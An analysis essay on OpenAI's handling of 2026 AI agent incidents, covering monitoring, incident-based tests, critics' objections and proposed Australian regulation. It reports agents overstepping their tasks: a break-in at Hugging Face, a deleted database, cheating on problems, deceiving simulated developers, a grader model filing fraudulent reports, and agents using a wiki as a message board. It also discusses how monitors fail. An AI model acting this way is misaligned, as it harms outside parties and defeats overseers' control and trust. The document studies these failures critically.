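OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this behaviour. A monitor should do well on the case engineers used to improve it, just as a model does well on its training examples.

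OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. GPT-6 Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and internal access was restricted at first. Since the model's public release in September, the company has monitored all external use that involves tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

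Monitoring works best against slow failures. For the most severe internal alerts, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That could have cut short the Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted for days, but it would have been too slow to save PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds. Developers have to require approval before actions that are fast and hard to undo, or make those actions reversible.

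Developers can also look for failures that nobody has named. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect them from users' responses, such as "I didn't ask you to delete that." This is less likely to work when the harm falls on someone outside the conversation, as it did with Services Australia.

### Whether tests built from incidents prevent later ones

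OpenAI says improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. It published no failure rates from before and after. It also changed training, monitoring and user controls during the same period, so even if failures fell, its account does not show how much the tests contributed.

Transformer reports that OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would cheat on hard problems under conditions like those behind the Hugging Face incident, and found a rate of 0.0%. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, was not reassured. He thought a fall from a high rate to almost zero on specific behaviours suggested "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI covering up individual problems and leaving their cause in place.

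In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz had made a similar objection to the July post. He praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but argued that its new safeguards mostly caught attempts to get around restrictions and did not remove the model's tendency to make them. In his view, a more capable model with the same tendency would find methods that the tests and monitors did not cover.

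Another test supports the critics. The UK's AI Security Institute built its own simulation of the summer's incidents, and Astra again took harmful actions outside its task, including deceiving simulated software developers. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it might have behaved better in a real environment. The institute replied that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task.

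The two results are compatible if Astra learned to avoid the situations in OpenAI's test more thoroughly than the general behaviour. They could also differ because the institute's test was harder. OpenAI acknowledges in an update to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

A developer could measure whether its fixes generalize by building tests from, for example, 20 incidents and using ten of them, chosen at random, to improve the model. If the failure rate falls from 30% to 0% on those ten and from 30% to 5% on the other ten, the model has learned something general. If it falls only to 28% on the other ten, the developer has mostly fixed individual cases. OpenAI's updated system card identifies which of its tests the company built after training, which helps readers judge whether its fixes generalize.

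Most of the 19 published cases are from May and June, but this may not mean that the problem has eased. OpenAI took months to find many of them, so failures from August and September might not yet have appeared on an October list. The newest case dates from 6 October, when a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed that case within ten days, which suggests that it now finds at least some failures sooner.

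### Who bears the risk of learning

OpenAI argues that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers need to learn from limited, monitored use. The July failures are good evidence for this. Earlier models tended to give up when they hit a restriction, so OpenAI had little experience of how a much more persistent model would behave. Running the old tests for longer would not have helped. Because only a small group of users had the model, OpenAI could find the failures and pause it before it reached millions of people.

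The argument also applies outside OpenAI. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his view that systems such as self-driving cars and booking agents need to encounter failures in real conditions to learn from them. She adds that people may be reluctant to be "guinea pigs" in the meantime.

A limited release restricts who can use an agent, but an agent with internet access can still affect anyone, including people who never chose to try it. Besides Services Australia and Hugging Face, agents disrupted DseWiki, a small German-language programming wiki. Fortune (2026), citing independent researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board for about two months and that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits. Its moderators had to delete the pages. The developer uses such failures to improve its model, but outsiders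 have to clean up and may not learn what happened for months.

The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, without the monitoring OpenAI recommends for a limited release, so OpenAI could fairly argue that it doesn't count against limited release. But it also shows that outsiders can be at risk before a release begins. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, so at least some of the exposure seems to have been avoidable. The incidents support OpenAI's claim that tests miss important failures, but they don't justify letting agents make their first mistakes on other people's systems.

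Australia's government wants to make AI developers more accountable for failures. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" crime for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from causing harm.

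The effect of a reporting duty will depend on when the deadline starts to run. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to report it. A deadline that runs from discovery would shorten only the second delay, and could discourage companies from looking for breaches.
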